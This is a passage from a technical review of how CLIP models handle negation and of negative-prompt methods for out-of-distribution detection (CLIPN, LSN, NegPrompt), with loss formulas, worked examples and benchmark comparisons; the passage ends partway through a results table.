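A more pessimistic explanation is that no embedding of this kind could represent negation, however good the encoder and its training. Brody (2023) gave an early proof along these lines in *On the Potential of CLIP for Compositional Logical Reasoning*. The proof requires an image to have a cosine of exactly 1 with every true description and exactly −1 with every false one. A photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog must then both have a cosine of 1 with "a cat or a dog", so their embeddings point in the same direction. "A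 dog" therefore cannot have a cosine of 1 with the dog photograph and −1 with the cat photograph. A useful model doesn't have to meet such a strict standard, and Brody leaves open what happens under a looser one.

Kang and colleagues set a looser standard, made up of inequalities. They assume a small set of objects, such as dog, cat and car, in which no object is a kind of another. Each object has one typical image and one text, and there are no more objects than the embedding has dimensions. They also assume ideal encoders that can place every image and text optimally, so any remaining failure must come from the embedding space itself. They claim that a space that represents basic image content correctly cannot also represent negation, and they make similar claims about spatial relations and about which attribute belongs to which object.

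They set three conditions for negation:

- "Dog" is less similar to "not a dog" than "cat" is.
- A photograph of a dog fits "not a dog" worse than it fits any other text, such as "cat".
- "Not a dog" and "not a cat" are more similar to each other than "dog" and "cat" are, because many things are neither.

A two-dimensional example shows the difficulty. Each text is represented by an arrow of length one from the centre of a clock face, with dog at 12 o'clock, cat at 4 and car at 8, and each photograph has the same arrow as its text. Any two of the three arrows are 120 degrees apart, so their cosine is −0.5. "Not a dog" should point away from the dog and be equally close to the cat and the car, so it belongs at 6 o'clock. Its cosine is −1 with the dog photograph and 0.5 with the other two. Similarly, "not a cat" belongs at 10 o'clock.

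The first two conditions now hold, but the third fails. "Not a dog" and "not a cat" are also 120 degrees apart, so their cosine is −0.5, the same as for "dog" and "cat". Moving the arrows doesn't help, because the second condition keeps "not a dog" between 4 and 8 o'clock and restricts the other two negated texts in the same way. Three arrows restricted like this cannot all be less than 120 degrees apart.

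The general proof has the same core. Kang and colleagues spread M objects evenly, so that the cosine between any two is −1/(M − 1) and all the arrows add up to zero. They then choose the vector n for "not a dog" that makes this total as large as possible:

n · (sum of all the other images) − n · (dog image)

Since all the images add up to zero, the images other than the dog image add up to its negative. The total is therefore −2 n · (dog image), which is largest when n points directly away from the dog image. But if "not a dog" is −dog and "not a cat" is −cat, the minus signs cancel, and the two negated prompts are only as similar as "dog" and "cat", while the third condition requires them to be more similar.

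### A gap in the proof

The three conditions only require some similarities to exceed others, so a vector can satisfy them all without maximizing that total.

The proof allows at least as many dimensions as objects, so the clock-face example, with its three objects, can have a third dimension. We can add an arrow of length one pointing straight up out of the clock. We can then build "not a dog" by adding 0.6 times the 6 o'clock arrow to 0.8 times the upward arrow, and the sum again has length one. We can build "not a cat" the same way from its own 10 o'clock arrow.

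| Cosine between | On the clock face | With the upward part | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not a dog" and a dog photograph | −1 | −0.6 | Below −0.5 |
| "Not a dog" and a cat photograph | 0.5 | 0.3 | Higher than with a dog photograph |
| "Not a dog" and "not a cat" | −0.5 | 0.46 | Above −0.5 |

All three conditions now hold. The plain texts and photographs haven't moved, so the space still represents basic content as well as before. The construction works for longer lists because M evenly spread objects take up only M − 1 dimensions and leave at least one free. All negated texts share the upward arrow, which is a little like the shared direction that Alshehri and colleagues measured in CLIP. The argument shows that one natural choice of vector fails but does not prove that negation is impossible.

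### Excluding a class is easier

Even if the proof had no gap, it would not rule out class exclusion. The condition that fails compares two texts, but a detector based on negation prompts only needs to compare images with texts. The flat version of "not a dog" works for that purpose. The dog photograph scores 1 with "dog" and −1 with "not a dog", while the cat photograph scores −0.5 with "dog" and 0.5 with "not a dog".

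This version gives a detector no information about an image beyond what the vector for "dog" already provides. It is the exact opposite of that vector, so its cosine with any image is the same value with the sign reversed. A useful vector for "not a dog" has to contain additional information, such as which unfamiliar images are easily mistaken for dogs.

Long lists also make the margins small. On the cat photograph, "not a dog" scores higher than "dog" by 2/(M − 1), which is 1 for three objects but only 0.002 for a thousand. These figures don't apply exactly to real CLIP embeddings, which are not evenly spread. The underlying difficulty is that things other than dogs lie in many different directions, and a single vector can't be close to all of them.

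Nobody seems to have replied directly to the negation proof. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) examines whether the embedding space inherently prevents CLIP from linking attributes to objects, the subject of another of the proofs, but does not cover negation.

Kang and colleagues conclude that neither retraining nor fine-tuning can repair CLIP. Their supporting fine-tuning experiment tested spatial relations, where the fine-tuned model stayed near chance, so it provides no direct evidence about negation. Their own method replaces the single cosine with a grid of comparisons between every text token and every image patch, which a small trained network then scores. When trained on COCO photographs, the method correctly answered 48.6% of NegBench's four-way questions on COCO and 49.0% on VOC2007, compared with 41.5% and 37.9% for the underlying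 CLIP model. When trained on synthetic images, it scored 38.8% and 35.2%, worse than CLIP on both datasets.

Avoiding the supposed geometric limit was therefore not enough to solve negation, and the choice of training data made a difference of 10 to 14 points. Kang and colleagues suggest that the gains on negation were small because their training captions followed templates, while the test captions are in natural language.

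### What each cause predicts

If the training captions cause this weakness, adding captions whose negations match the pictures should help CLIP handle negation, and enough varied captions should remove most of the weakness. The improvement should also extend to wordings and tasks that the new captions don't cover. Park and colleagues trained a model on such captions, and it scores higher on their negation tests.

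If the contrastive shortcut is also a cause, the number of negated captions matters less than which other captions are in the batch. Adding a million more captions like "a beach with no people" would help little if the nouns alone were still enough to match each caption to its image. Putting "a beach with people" in the same batch should help much more. For texts that only say what is absent, the loss would also have to stop treating every other image in the batch as a mismatch.

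If the limit is geometric, the gains should level off however many captions one adds, or better negation should make ordinary recognition worse. Alshehri and colleagues' ranking test seems to support this. On four versions of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned on negated captions, the negated text gave the right order only 10.9% to 19.0% of the time, compared with 11.2% for ordinary CLIP. They conclude that fine-tuning addresses the wrong problem, because a single similarity score mostly adds up the evidence for whatever objects the text names. They instead score each object separately and apply the "not" afterwards, which raised accuracy on the COCO questions in NegBench from 27.2% to 65.2%.

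CLIP's space already contains a good vector for "no dog". The embedding of a plain text like "a dog" ranks the photographs correctly 88% of the time, so the vector pointing the opposite way would rank them correctly for "no dog" just as often. The fine-tuned text encoders don't put "no dog" anywhere near that vector, but cosine similarity doesn't prevent them from doing so. A text encoder trained on suitable captions with a suitable loss should therefore be able to learn to exclude a single class.

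## CLIPN: a second text encoder trained to say "no"

CLIPN ("CLIP saying no") attempts to train such an encoder. Like MCM, it needs only an image and the list of class names at test time. But it also gives every class name a "no" text, which a separate text encoder turns into an embedding. Miyai and colleagues list CLIPN in their survey as the only zero-shot OOD detector that relies on additional training with outside data.

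### Three encoders, only one of them trained

In *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection*, Wang and colleagues start from an existing CLIP model trained on LAION-2B. They freeze its image and text encoders and train only a copy of the text encoder, which becomes the "no" text encoder. Because the original encoders don't change, CLIPN chooses among the listed classes exactly as the underlying CLIP model would.

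Wang and colleagues train CLIPN on CC3M (Conceptual Captions), a collection of 3.3 million images with captions taken from web pages. Training runs for ten epochs in batches of 2,048 pairs, or about 16,000 steps. It uses neither labelled ID images nor the user's class list, so one trained model works for any list.

Every caption needs a "no" version, and the simplest way to make one is to insert the caption into a handwritten template. The template is picked at random each time during training from a pool that includes "a photo without {caption}", "a photo not appearing {caption}" and "a photo not containing {caption}". For example, "a dog on a beach" might become "a photo without a dog on a beach".

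The other way replaces the negating words with 16 trainable vectors, followed by the ordinary tokens of the caption. Training adjusts these vectors together with the "no" text encoder. The encoder therefore receives no English negation, and any meaning the vectors have comes from the loss. The main results use this version. The research group did not choose the number 16 through a search, according to the notes it published with the code on its GitHub account, xmed-lab.

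### The image-text binary-opposite loss

For image i and caption j, write s for the cosine similarity between the image and the plain caption, and n for the cosine similarity between the image and the "no" version. CLIPN turns these into a "no" probability with a softmax over just the two of them:

qᵢⱼ = exp(nᵢⱼ/τ) / [exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) + exp(nᵢⱼ/τ)]

The temperature τ is again learned. The formula includes no other captions, so q depends only on which of the two texts fits the image better and by how much.

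The image-text binary-opposite loss sets a target of 0 for q when the caption belongs to the image and a target of 1 when it belongs to any other image in the batch. For a batch of N pairs, the loss is:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log(1 − qᵢᵢ) − 1/(N(N − 1)) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ log qᵢⱼ

Suppose a photograph has a cosine of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.32 with the "no" version. At τ = 0.01, q is 0.88, and the pair adds 2.13 to the first sum. If training lowers the cosine with the "no" version to 0.28, q falls to 0.12 and the pair adds 0.13.

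This loss avoids the problem Kang and colleagues ran into with "an image without a turtle", because it counts the "no" version of a caption as a match for every image except the caption's own.

The nouns can still be enough, however. Suppose a "no" text has a cosine of 0.20 with every image. If the plain caption has a cosine of 0.30 with its own image and 0.10 with the others, then q is 0.00005 for its own image and 0.99995 for the rest, and the loss is almost zero. This "no" text carries no information about images and works only as a fixed cutoff of 0.20 on the plain caption's cosine. To learn more than that, the "no" encoder needs batches with captions that nearly fit the wrong image, and random batches contain few of them.

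### When another caption also fits

The loss treats the "no" version of every other caption in the batch as true of the image. This is wrong whenever another caption also describes the image, which is fairly common in CC3M because its makers replaced names with general terms. *Large-scale representation learning from visually grounded untranscribed speech* (2019) gives an example in which a text about the musician Justin Timberlake became "pop artist performs at the festival in a city", a caption that fits many concert photographs. *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* (2023) also found that the dataset's captions tend to use generic nouns such as "person" and "background", while the paper's own captioning model, DiscriTune, favours more precise ones such as "dress" and "lake".

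In *FFF*, Bulat, Ouali and Tzimiropoulos (2024) took batches of 1,000 CC3M image-caption pairs and used CLIP to rank all the captions in a batch by how well they matched each image. An image's own caption often ranked below others, many of which could also describe the image correctly. For example, the caption of one old street photograph described looking west past a building, but CLIP ranked a caption about looking east along a city in the 1930s higher. CLIPN's batches are twice as large, so they contain twice as many captions that might fit each image.

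Nobody seems to have counted the false targets in CLIPN's own batches, but very general captions give a rough upper estimate. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports that an automatic detector found people in 4.16 million images of CC12M, a similar collection of about 12 million. The "no" version of the caption "a person" would therefore be false for about 35% of the other images, or roughly 700 in a batch of 2,048. Most captions are much more specific, and one that fits one image in a thousand would have about two false targets in each batch.

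The loss's averaging limits the harm from false targets. Suppose a caption fits a share r of the other images, and the model cannot tell its own image from those. The correct target then pulls q towards 0 with a weight of 1, and the false targets pull it towards 1 with a combined weight of r. The loss is lowest at q = r/(1 + r), which is 0.26 for the caption "a person" and 0.001 for the more specific one. Because r is at most 1, this value never exceeds one half, so false targets make the "no" probability less decisive for general captions but don't reverse it on average.

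That calculation assumes that each caption describes its image. In a sample of 4,000 CC3M captions, at least two of three raters judged 90.3% to be good, so perhaps one caption in ten is doubtful. When a caption doesn't describe its image, its "no" version is true, so the target of 0 is wrong.

False targets measurably reduce accuracy in ordinary contrastive training. When Bulat and colleagues corrected them for a model trained on CC3M, its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose from 18.6% to 21.3%. The same correction might help CLIPN. Filling the batches with similar captions, so that the model can't rely on nouns alone, would make the problem worse. Kim, Shim and Lee (2025) found in *FALCON* that when they selected very similar pairs and filtered them badly, up to 60% of the supposed mismatches were matches.

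### The text semantic-opposite loss

A second loss acts on the texts alone. The text semantic-opposite loss pushes each caption's plain embedding g and its "no" embedding gⁿᵒ apart:

L = average over the batch of (2 − ‖g − gⁿᵒ‖)

Both embeddings have length one, so the distance between them is at most 2, when they point in opposite directions. The loss is then 0, compared with 0.59 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are identical. The formula printed in the paper subtracts the sum of all the distances from a single 2, so it equals 0 for opposite embeddings only if the batch contains one pair. The two versions differ by a constant, which doesn't affect training.

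The total loss is the sum of the two, and they cannot both reach zero. CLIP's cosines are around 0.1 even for mismatches, so if "no dog" were the exact opposite of "dog", a photograph of a car would have a cosine of 0.1 with "dog" and −0.1 with "no dog". At τ = 0.01, q would be about two in a billion, and CLIPN would never match any image to "no dog". The image-text loss has to keep the "no" embedding from becoming that exact opposite. In practice, adding the text loss still raised AUROC by about two points.

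### Two decision rules

At test time, class names replace the captions. CLIPN inserts each name into a set of plain prompts and a set of "no" prompts, then sums the embeddings within each set. For each class, an ordinary softmax over the plain texts gives a probability pⱼ, and the two-way softmax gives a "no" probability qⱼ. Wang and colleagues propose two ways to combine them.

Competing-to-win uses only the class with the highest probability. Its ID score is 1 − q for that class, and it accepts the image if the score is at least one half. For example, if the top class is "cat", it accepts the image when "cat" fits at least as well as "no cat".

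Agreeing-to-differ uses all the classes. It reduces each class probability in proportion to its "no" probability and gives what is left over to an additional, unknown class:

p(unknown) = 1 − [(1 − q₁)p₁ + … + (1 − q_C)p_C]

C is the number of ID classes, and the sum in brackets is the ID score. The rule rejects the image if the unknown class has a higher probability than every listed class had before the reduction.

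The rules can disagree. Take an image and a list of three classes:

| | Cow | Cat | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class probability p | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| "No" probability q | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| (1 − q) × p | 0.0100 | 0.2550 | 0.0025 |

Competing-to-win takes the top class, cat, and compares 0.30 for "cat" with 0.70 for "no cat", so it rejects the image. Agreeing-to-differ sums the bottom row to 0.2675, which leaves 0.7325 for the unknown class. That is below cat's 0.85, so this rule accepts the image. If the "no" probability for cat were 0.90 instead of 0.70, the unknown class would get 0.9025, and both rules would reject the image.

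Agreeing-to-differ accepts an image when the ID score is at least 1 minus the highest class probability, so the higher that probability is, the harder it is for the "no" text to get the image rejected. At τ = 0.01, CLIP gave the tiger in the first section a 99.8% probability of being a cat. Agreeing-to-differ rejects the tiger only if the "no cat" probability is above 0.998, which requires the image's cosine similarity to "no cat" to be 0.062 higher than its similarity to "cat". Competing-to-win rejects it if the similarity to "no cat" is higher by any amount.

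Wang and colleagues introduced agreeing-to-differ because they considered competing-to-win slightly too aggressive, especially when the top class is barely ahead of the others. But agreeing-to-differ can be stricter in those cases. Suppose CLIP splits a photograph of a husky between husky and malamute, with 0.45 each, and the "no" probability is 0.45 for both. The remaining 0.10 goes to classes with a "no" probability of 0.95. Competing-to-win accepts the image. Agreeing-to-differ computes a score of 0.50, gives the unknown class the other 0.50, and rejects the husky. ImageNet-1k has many such pairs of similar breeds.

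### What "threshold-free" means

Wang and colleagues call both rules threshold-free because the user doesn't have to choose a cutoff. MCM requires one, and it's hard to choose well without examples of the unfamiliar images. Avoiding that choice would be a practical advantage even if the rules' error rates were no better than MCM's.

AUROC and FPR95 don't measure this advantage. AUROC is computed over all thresholds and FPR95 at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, so neither uses competing-to-win's cutoff of one half. That cutoff could accept 99% of ID images or 60% without changing either figure.

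The gap is wider for agreeing-to-differ, because it doesn't decide by applying a fixed threshold to its score. It accepts the image in the table, which has a score of 0.2675, because cat has a probability of 0.85. It would reject another image with the same score and a top probability of 0.60, so no single threshold on the score can reproduce both decisions.

The paper tests the actual rule once, with CIFAR-10 as the ID set and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, as the OOD set. Agreeing-to-differ wrongly accepted 45 OOD images, while maximum softmax probability (MSP) wrongly accepted 666, 410 and 171 at thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. But the paper doesn't report how many CIFAR-10 images each method rejected, which is also needed to judge the rule, since a detector that rejected every image would wrongly accept none.

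### Results on ImageNet-1k

CLIPN with agreeing-to-differ had the best averages in the paper with ImageNet-1k as the class list, the usual four OOD sets and a ViT-B/16 image encoder. The last four columns show FPR95 on each set.

| Method | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 | iNaturalist | SUN | Textures | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.76% | 42.74% | 30.91% | 37.59% | 57.77% | 44.69% |
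| CLIPN, competing-to-win | 86.35% | 38.59% | 28.58% | 31.64% | 56.59% | 37.55% |
| CLIPN, agreeing-to-differ | 93.10% | 31.10% | 23.94% | 26.17% | 40.83% | 33.45% |

Agreeing-to-differ improves on MCM by 2.34 points of AUROC and 11.64 points of FPR95, and beats it on all four sets. The comparison is complicated because Wang and colleagues copied MCM's figures from its original paper instead of running it on their own backbone. The abstract of *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* in the conference record also gives smaller margins: at least 1.1 and 7.37 points.

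Competing-to-win has a lower FPR95 than MCM but also a much lower AUROC, so it must do worse than MCM at some stricter thresholds, where a detector accepts fewer than 95% of the ID images. This is probably because it relies on a single "no" text. If that text fails to match an unfamiliar image, the score can be close to 1, as high as for a typical ID image. Agreeing-to-differ also uses CLIP's confidence in the class, so an image whose probability is spread over many poorly fitting classes gets a low score.

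The figures also vary between training runs. xmed-lab published three runs of a slightly improved version, which adds an averaged "no" prompt. For agreeing-to-differ, the average over the four sets was as follows:

| Run | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.6% | 32.8% |
| 2 | 94.3% | 26.0% |
| 3 | 93.4% | 29.6% |

The runs differ by almost 7 points of FPR95 despite using the same method and data. Even the worst run is about 10 points better than MCM's published figure, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain the whole gain. But another method that beats a single CLIPN run by three or four points may not be better.

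With the smaller ViT-B/32 encoder, agreeing-to-differ had an AUROC of 90.53% and an FPR95 of 40.07%. The best values among the older scores that Wang and colleagues ran on this encoder were 86.41% and 63.32%. Agreeing-to-differ therefore lowered FPR95 by 23 points, but the comparison doesn't include MCM, which was by far the strongest competing method on ViT-B/16.

CLIPN is no longer the best method on this test. NegLabel, which requires no training, has an FPR95 of 25.40%. *Enhancing Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection via the Refinement of Foreground and Background* (2026) reports an FPR95 of 28.16% for a method that trains on one labelled photograph per class. That method's AUROC is 93.22%, about the same as CLIPN's.

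The four sets are also a poor test of how CLIPN handles lookalikes, for which an explicit "not a cat" should help most. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) measured an FPR95 of 31.9% for MCM on iNaturalist but 88.7% on SSB-hard, whose classes are much closer in meaning to ImageNet's. The CLIPN paper reports no ImageNet result on such a set.

### Results on CIFAR

In the CIFAR tests, the OOD images look more like the ID images. One test uses all of CIFAR-100 as the ID set and takes OOD images from CIFAR-10, ImageNet-R and LSUN. In the other two, Wang and colleagues divide the classes of a single dataset into ID and OOD groups and average the results over five splits. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95.

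| Test | MSP | Competing-to-win | Agreeing-to-differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 against other collections | 81.81% / 69.11% | 86.56% / 53.30% | 89.57% / 47.75% |
| CIFAR-10, divided | 85.58% / 68.68% | 89.15% / 53.43% | 90.08% / 53.21% |
| CIFAR-100, divided | 74.76% / 84.29% | 81.29% / 66.91% | 82.51% / 65.98% |

CLIPN beats MSP in every test, and the two rules' results are much closer here than on ImageNet. The error rates remain high, though. When the unfamiliar classes came from CIFAR-100 itself, CLIPN accepted two thirds of the OOD images at the 95% setting.

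MSP is also a weak baseline. ODIN, a score developed for conventional classifiers, had a lower FPR95 on ImageNet-R than agreeing-to-differ (48.65% compared with 60.07%). On the divided collections, the closest competing method is ZOC, which resembles the negative-label methods because it generates names for possible unfamiliar classes. ZOC improved on its own MSP baseline by 5 points of AUROC on CIFAR-10 and 4 on CIFAR-100, while CLIPN improved on its own by 4.5 and 7.75. Only these gains are comparable, because the two methods used different pretrained models, and CLIPN's gain is clearly larger only on CIFAR-100.

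### Cost and stated limits

Training CLIPN takes less computation per step than training CLIP, because only the "no" text encoder and its prompt vectors need updating. In the ViT-B/32 version, that encoder has 37.8 million of the 163.5 million parameters across the model's three encoders. Wang and colleagues timed both models with 16 images per step on a machine with four RTX 3090 graphics cards. With ViT-B/32, a step took 0.22 seconds for CLIP and 0.14 seconds for CLIPN. With the larger ViT-L/14, CLIPN reduced the time per step from 0.58 to 0.24 seconds and memory use from 18.9 to 6.6 gigabytes.

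MCM and NegLabel, however, need no training, and Miyai and colleagues consider the resources needed to train CLIPN a drawback. They add that a trained CLIPN works in many domains without further training and performs comparably to methods that learn from a few labelled images.

Using the trained model takes almost no extra computation or memory, because CLIPN can compute the embeddings of the class names once and store them. For ImageNet-1k, the "no" texts add 1,000 embeddings of 512 numbers each, or about half a million numbers.

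Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown CLIPN can be extended to locate unfamiliar objects within an image, either by drawing a box around them or marking their pixels. They are also unsure whether it works on specialised images, such as medical scans and satellite photographs, because CLIP's own abilities on such images are not well understood.

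## Negative prompts learned from labelled images

Unlike CLIPN, several detectors train on labelled ID images. They keep both of CLIP's encoders frozen and use these images to learn vectors that replace words such as "not a photo of a". None of them trains on real OOD images, so they have to learn what falls outside the ID classes from images of those classes.

### Learning a prompt instead of writing one

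CoOp (Zhou et al., 2022) replaces the token vectors for "a photo of a" with trainable vectors of 512 numbers each and leaves the class name in place. For each labelled photograph, it computes the usual softmax over the class prompts and adjusts the trainable vectors to make the correct class more probable. The learned vectors needn't correspond to English words. CoCoOp, a follow-up from the same year, adds a small network that computes a vector from each image and adds it to every trainable vector. This adapts the prompt to the image, but the text encoder has to process every prompt again for every image.

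Both methods learn positive prompts, which should match images of the class they name. Applying MCM's score to these prompts turns either method into an OOD detector. The resulting detectors are useful baselines because they learn from labelled ID images but have no negative prompts.

### LSN: separate negative prompts for every class

After finding that hand-written prompts with "not" failed, Nie and colleagues designed a detector called "Learn to Say No" (LSN). They argue that ordinary classification teaches a model too little about each class. Pointed ears are enough to tell a cat from a horse, but a tiger has similar ears. To recognise images that are not of cats, a classifier must rely on features that cats lack. If a tiger has one of those features, it matches both "cat" and "not a cat", which lowers the detector's confidence.

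LSN learns one positive template for all classes, using either CoOp or CoCoOp, and three negative prompts for each class. They differ because the name "cat" conveys most of what a picture of a cat should contain, but very little about the many ways a picture can fail to show one. Each negative prompt consists of 16 trainable vectors followed by the class name. For ImageNet-1k, that makes 3,000 negative prompts with about 24.6 million trainable numbers in total.

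Write n₁, …, n_K for the cosines between an image and the negative prompts of the K classes. For an image of class y, the loss is:

L = −log( exp(−n_y/τ) / [exp(−n₁/τ) + … + exp(−n_K/τ)] )

This is CoOp's loss with a minus sign in front of every cosine. The loss is low when an image matches its own class's negative prompt less than those of the other classes. Suppose a cat photograph has cosines of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.30 with the negative prompts for cat, dog and car. At the training temperature of 0.05, the loss is 0.55. If training changes the cosines to 0.05, 0.35 and 0.40, the loss falls to 0.003.

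Another term keeps a class's three negative prompts from becoming copies of one another. It is 0.1 times the sum of the absolute cosines between each pair of their embeddings. The term is zero when the three embeddings are at right angles to one another, so it encourages the prompts to respond to different features.

Nie and colleagues want "not a cat" to match every image that doesn't show a cat, but the loss only requires a cat photograph to match "not a cat" less than it matches "not a dog" and "not a car". Raising all three cosines by 0.1 would leave the loss unchanged. Negative embeddings that point directly away from the ordinary class embeddings could also satisfy this requirement, but they would give the detector no new information. The training images include no tigers, so nothing guarantees that a tiger will match "not a cat" well.

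### How LSN scores an image

LSN takes the largest softmax probability among the positive prompts and subtracts the smallest one among the negative prompts:

S = maxᵢ exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K)] − minᵢ exp(nᵢ/5) / [exp(n₁/5) + … + exp(n_K/5)]

The first part is MCM's usual score. The second part uses a temperature of 5 because the negative prompts were trained at five times the temperature of the positive ones (0.05 instead of 0.01), so their cosines must differ five times as much to give the same confidence. The formula has only one negative cosine per class, and Nie and colleagues don't explain how they get it from the three negative prompts.

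The next table reuses the three photographs from the MCM example, with the list cat, dog, car, and adds invented cosines for the negative prompts.

| Photograph | "Not cat" | "Not dog" | "Not car" | Largest positive | Smallest negative | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.363 | 0.319 | 0.044 |
| Tiger | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.354 | 0.329 | 0.025 |
| Blurred cat | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.351 | 0.323 | 0.028 |

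MCM ranked the tiger above the blurred cat, but LSN ranks it below because, in the example, the tiger matches "not cat" much better than the blurred cat does. A threshold of 0.026 would therefore accept both cats and reject the tiger.

LSN picks the largest positive probability and the smallest negative probability independently, so they can come from different classes. If the tiger had a cosine of 0.30 with "not cat" and 0.22 with "not dog", its score would still be 0.025, even though "not cat" would now fit it far better. The negative part of the score therefore measures how clearly any one class's negative prompt stands out as a poor match, not whether the image belongs to the class that fits it best. MCM similarly measures how clearly one class stands out as a good match.

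### What LSN scores

Nie and colleagues tested LSN with CLIP-B/16 on ImageNet-1k and on ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 of its classes, using the usual four OOD sets. They trained on 64 labelled images per class for ImageNet-1k (64,000 in total) and 128 per class for ImageNet-100 (12,800 in total). Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95.

| Method | Sees labelled ID images? | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-1k |
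|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | No | 94.48% / 32.58% | 90.62% / 43.55% |
| CLIPN | No | not given | 93.10% / 31.10% |
| CoCoOp | Yes | 97.06% / 14.86% | 91.61% / 38.63% |
| LSN with CoOp | Yes | 97.64% / 10.49% | 92.33% / 31.97% |
| LSN with CoCoOp | Yes | 98.05% / 8.56% | 92.96% / 30.22% |

The fall from 32.58% to 8.56% on ImageNet-100 is the paper's most striking result, but it compares a method that uses 12,800 labelled images with one that uses none. CoCoOp, which learns only positive prompts from labelled images, already lowers the figure to 14.86%.

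On ImageNet-1k, LSN and CLIPN are nearly tied. LSN's FPR95 is 0.88 points better and its AUROC is 0.14 points worse. The FPR95 gap is small compared with the variation between CLIPN's training runs, which was almost 7 points. LSN avoids training on millions of captioned images, but it needs labelled photographs of every class on the list, so adding a class means collecting more.

LSN's advantage over MCM also shrinks with 1,000 ImageNet classes, where it cuts FPR95 by less than a third, compared with about three quarters for 10, 20 or 100 classes. Having fewer images per class may be part of the reason, since Nie and colleagues found that negative prompts did poorly with few images and gained more than positive prompts from extra ones. But they also report that the gains eventually stop because the prompts have too few trainable parameters.

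LSN reduces errors on lookalikes. In one test, 20 classes of CIFAR-100 were ID and the other 80 were OOD. The FPR95 was 79.18% for MCM, 69.38% for CoCoOp and 51.27% for LSN with CoCoOp, so LSN still accepted about half of the OOD images despite training on labelled examples. CLIPN had an FPR95 of 65.98% on a similar division without training on any of the images.

LSN takes about twice as long as CoOp to train and run. The CoCoOp version, which has the best ImageNet results, is probably much slower still, because its prompts change with each image. In *Knowledge Regularized Negative Feature Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) timed their own implementations of negative prompts. Testing took 21.5 milliseconds with fixed prompts and 936.1 milliseconds with prompts that depended on the image.

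### NegPrompt: two templates for all classes

*Learning Transferable Negative Prompts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes NegPrompt, which learns two negative templates and uses them for every class. Each template has 16 vectors followed by the class name, so training adjusts 16,384 numbers, while LSN adjusts 1,500 times as many. This design is a little surprising, since a shared negative template had failed badly with LSN's loss. Its advantage is that the user can add a new class just by inserting its name into the existing templates.

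CoOp first learns a positive template, which then stays fixed. The negative templates start as copies of it and are trained in a second stage, because learning both kinds at once ruined detection.

NegPrompt scores an image like MCM, except that the negative prompts also compete in the softmax:

S = maxᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ) / [sum of exp(s/τ) over the K positive prompts + sum of exp(n/τ) over the 2K negative prompts]

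Suppose the tiger has a cosine of 0.27 with "cat", 0.28 and 0.26 with the two negative prompts for cat, and 0.20 with the other negative prompts. At τ = 0.01, the negative prompts lower its score from 0.998 under MCM to 0.24. An ordinary cat with a cosine of 0.30 with "cat", 0.27 and 0.26 with the negative prompts for cat, and 0.19 with the rest still scores 0.94. The negative prompts work much like NegLabel's negative labels, except that they are built from the ID class names.

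This score compares "cat" directly with "not a cat", which LSN's score does not. But it compares "cat" with the other negative prompts too, so the tiger could also score low because it happened to match "not a car".

### Does the separation loss separate?

NegPrompt's negative templates should match OOD images better than ID images. Li and colleagues have no OOD images to train on, so they try to push the negative prompts away from the ID images instead. Their main loss takes a softmax over the M = 2K negative prompts alone, which gives probabilities F₁, …, F_M, and compares it with a uniform distribution:

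L = −(1/M) × [log F₁ + … + log F_M]

The loss is lowest when all the negative prompts match the image equally well. Like MCM's score, it doesn't change when all the cosines shift by the same amount, so it is the same whether every negative prompt has a cosine of 0.10 or 0.30 with the image. The formula therefore doesn't support Li and colleagues' claim that minimising the loss drives the negative embeddings away from the ID images.

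The difference greatly affects the final score. The ordinary cat has cosines of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.14 with the positive prompts for cat, dog and car. The negative prompts start as copies of the positive ones, so their cosines are the same and the cat's initial score at τ = 0.01 is only 0.33. Training can minimise the loss by moving all six negative cosines to their average of 0.213, which raises the score to 0.999. Moving them all to 0.30 minimises the loss equally well but lowers the score to 0.14, and the detector would probably reject the cat.

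The loss is useful because a cat photograph initially matches the two negative prompts for cat best, and making the six cosines equal lowers those two relative to the rest. However, the loss does not push the average cosine up or down.

The other two losses don't supply that pressure. One (weight 0.1) pulls each negative embedding towards the positive embedding of the same class, so that the negative prompts don't drift far from all images. If anything, this raises their match with ID images. The other (weight 0.05) pushes the two negative embeddings of each class apart.

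Li and colleagues adapted the idea from outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to spread its probability evenly over the ID classes when it sees an outlier. This lowers the largest class probability, which is the detection score. NegPrompt's loss spreads probability evenly over the negative prompts only, but its score also depends on how the negative prompts compare with the positive ones, a comparison the loss leaves out. Ordinary classification training with all the prompts in one softmax would avoid this problem, because the correct class's probability falls whenever the negative prompts match an ID image better.

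The trained templates nevertheless behave roughly as intended. Li and colleagues compared each image's highest similarity to any positive prompt with its highest similarity to any negative prompt. On average, ID images were more similar to the positive prompts, and images from each of the four OOD sets were more similar to the negative prompts. The loss allows this result but does not require it, so the starting point, the other losses and the short training (10 epochs, or 15 according to the appendix) presumably help.

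### What NegPrompt scores

NegPrompt trains on 16 labelled images per class. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues trained on images from only the first 100 ImageNet classes, then inserted the names of the other 900 into the finished templates. The table compares both versions with other detectors on ImageNet-1k.

| Detector | Labelled ID images | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | None | 90.76% | 42.74% |
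| CLIPN | None | 93.10% | 31.10% |
| NegLabel | None | 94.21% | 25.40% |
| LSN | 64,000 | 92.96% | 30.22% |
| CoOp | 16,000 | 91.78% | 38.94% |
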